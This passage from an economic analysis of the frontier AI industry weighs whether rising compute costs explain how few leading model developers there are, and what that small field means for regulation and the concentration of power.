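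That is still enough to pay for large training runs. A run with a tenth of Grok 4's computing would cost about $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the cost of the largest run has grown 3.5-fold a year since July 2025, a tenth of that cost would now be about $370 million. Final runs took 12% to 23% of research computing at Z.ai and MiniMax, so all the research computing behind such a run might cost $1.6 billion to $3 billion. A Chinese developer with a quarter of the $27 billion could pay for that at least twice, if it could get the chips.

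### Other entrants

More companies in China are building their own language models from scratch. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) describes three big technology companies that have started doing so, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. But Caixin Global (2025) found that most Chinese AI start-ups were moving from consumer apps to industry-specific products because costs had become prohibitive.

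Meta is trying to return to the frontier of AI development. In mid-2025 it reorganised its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered leading researchers very large pay packages. Late that year it began signing large contracts to rent computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025 it probably had about 57% as much computing power for frontier AI as OpenAI. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up.

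Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two American start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025. Neither released a general-purpose model that year to rival those of the leading developers. OpenAI spent about $2 billion on research computing every three months in 2025, and under its 2026 plan it would spend that amount in about one month. A start-up can raise enough to do serious research, but it would need far more to match the leading developers' budgets for even one year.

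### Cost against the other causes

If cost were reducing the number of leaders, research budgets should be growing faster than the revenue available to pay for them. As with chipmakers, the number of equal firms a market can support is roughly

N = iM/F

where M is now OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, from Epoch AI (2026), F is OpenAI's research computing and i is the share of revenue left for research. The table sets i at 65%, Rhodium Group's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin.

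| Date | Combined revenue, annual rate | Research computing per leader | Leaders supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | $5 billion (2024) | 0.8 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | $8 billion (2025) | 2.4 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $25 billion (2026 plan) | 2.7 |

The number of leading developers that revenue could support has risen, because revenue grew 16-fold while research computing grew fivefold. Early in 2025, revenue could not have supported even one. Investors and parent companies covered the shortfall, and they still do for most developers. The calculation leaves out staff and other costs, which would lower the number, and the AI revenue of Google and other companies, which would raise it.

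This could reverse quickly. If revenue only doubled over the next year while research budgets tripled again, the number would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. A fall in share prices would hurt the followers first, because they have the least revenue. DeepSeek's reported valuation of $74 billion is 74 times its yearly revenue by Epoch AI's estimate and about 150 times by Rhodium Group's, compared with 21 times for Anthropic.

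Product revenue explains the ranking of the leading developers better than access to money does. Google, Meta and SpaceX all have large businesses outside AI, yet Anthropic, which has none, has the highest revenue from models. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 89% of the combined revenue of 34 AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information reported by The Decoder. That revenue helps the two companies raise money and rent more computing, so its effect is hard to separate from that of cost.

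For Chinese developers, chips are probably a tighter limit than money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* cites both as limits on investment in AI infrastructure, which it projects will reach $139 billion in China this year, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. A company short only of money would normally welcome more customers, but Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

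The shortage comes partly from US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls raise the cost of keeping up but have not driven Chinese developers out. They responded with designs that activate only part of a model for each word, which gives better results for the same amount of computing. The political divide has also reduced the competition they face at home, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China. Supply may now be improving. Rhodium Group says domestic chip output has risen and shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip began in August.

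Rising costs therefore seem to have limited who can lead more than who can take part. The best evidence that cost pushes developers out is Inflection, Adept and the Chinese start-ups that left consumer apps. The evidence against this is that several followers spend a small fraction of what the leaders do, and at least three rich companies have not overtaken two start-ups.

### Chipmakers, data centre owners and model developers

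Concentration differs at each of the three layers of the industry:

| Layer | Companies at the front | Concentration | Newcomers since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chipmakers | 3 | TSMC has most of the outside customers | none |
| Data centre owners | 4 very large, several smaller | four companies account for about three-quarters of the 2026 capex of nine | SpaceX, through xAI |
| Model developers | 3 to 5, and about 10 within a year of the best | two earn about 90% of the revenue of the eight in the table above | Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

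Chipmaking is the layer with the slowest-growing costs, but it also has the fewest companies. The cost of a fab takes years to double, while the cost of a training run doubles in months. Yet no chipmaker has joined the leading three since 2018, and four of the model developers are less than six years old. New developers can rent what they need and learn from published methods, which new chipmakers can't do. We therefore can't reliably predict the number of firms from cost growth unless we also know how easily newcomers can avoid the cost.

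Model developers are also less independent than their number suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from competitors such as Google and SpaceX. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of the computing it used, according to Epoch AI. If SpaceX gave Anthropic notice on the Colossus data center, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace more than 300 megawatts of capacity.

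### What a small field means for oversight

A regulator can get to know five companies much better than fifty. Companies may also take fewer risks when they have fewer competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can each give up some safety to develop AI faster. The danger depends on how careful the winning team is, and adding teams can increase it because each has more reason to give up safety. The model assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything, unlike today's market, where several developers sell similar products.

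The number of companies a regulator has to oversee also depends on how the rule sets its threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and Grok 4 used 50 times that. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that if recent trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Over the same period, it expected the number of models using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to reach only 11 a year. A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the list short, but it would stop covering older models even though they are no less dangerous than before.

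The argument against having only a few frontier developers is that each has more power. Korinek and Vipra warn that as AI becomes more capable, market concentration could become an unprecedented accumulation of power. A large developer can already choose between governments. Anthropic says it will add computing capacity in democratic countries whose legal and regulatory frameworks support large-scale investment. A government that hopes to attract a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars has a reason to be lenient with the company that would use it. Governments will also find it harder to suspend a company for breaking a rule if only two or three companies can supply the best models.

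Supervising only the leading developers would give a regulator limited control over frontier capabilities. If open models keep trailing by about seven months, anyone with enough computing power could run a model of similar ability about seven months after the leaders release theirs. The regulator would then have to deal with every company that hosts such a model, and 27 companies were selling access to GLM 5.3 Flash within three weeks.
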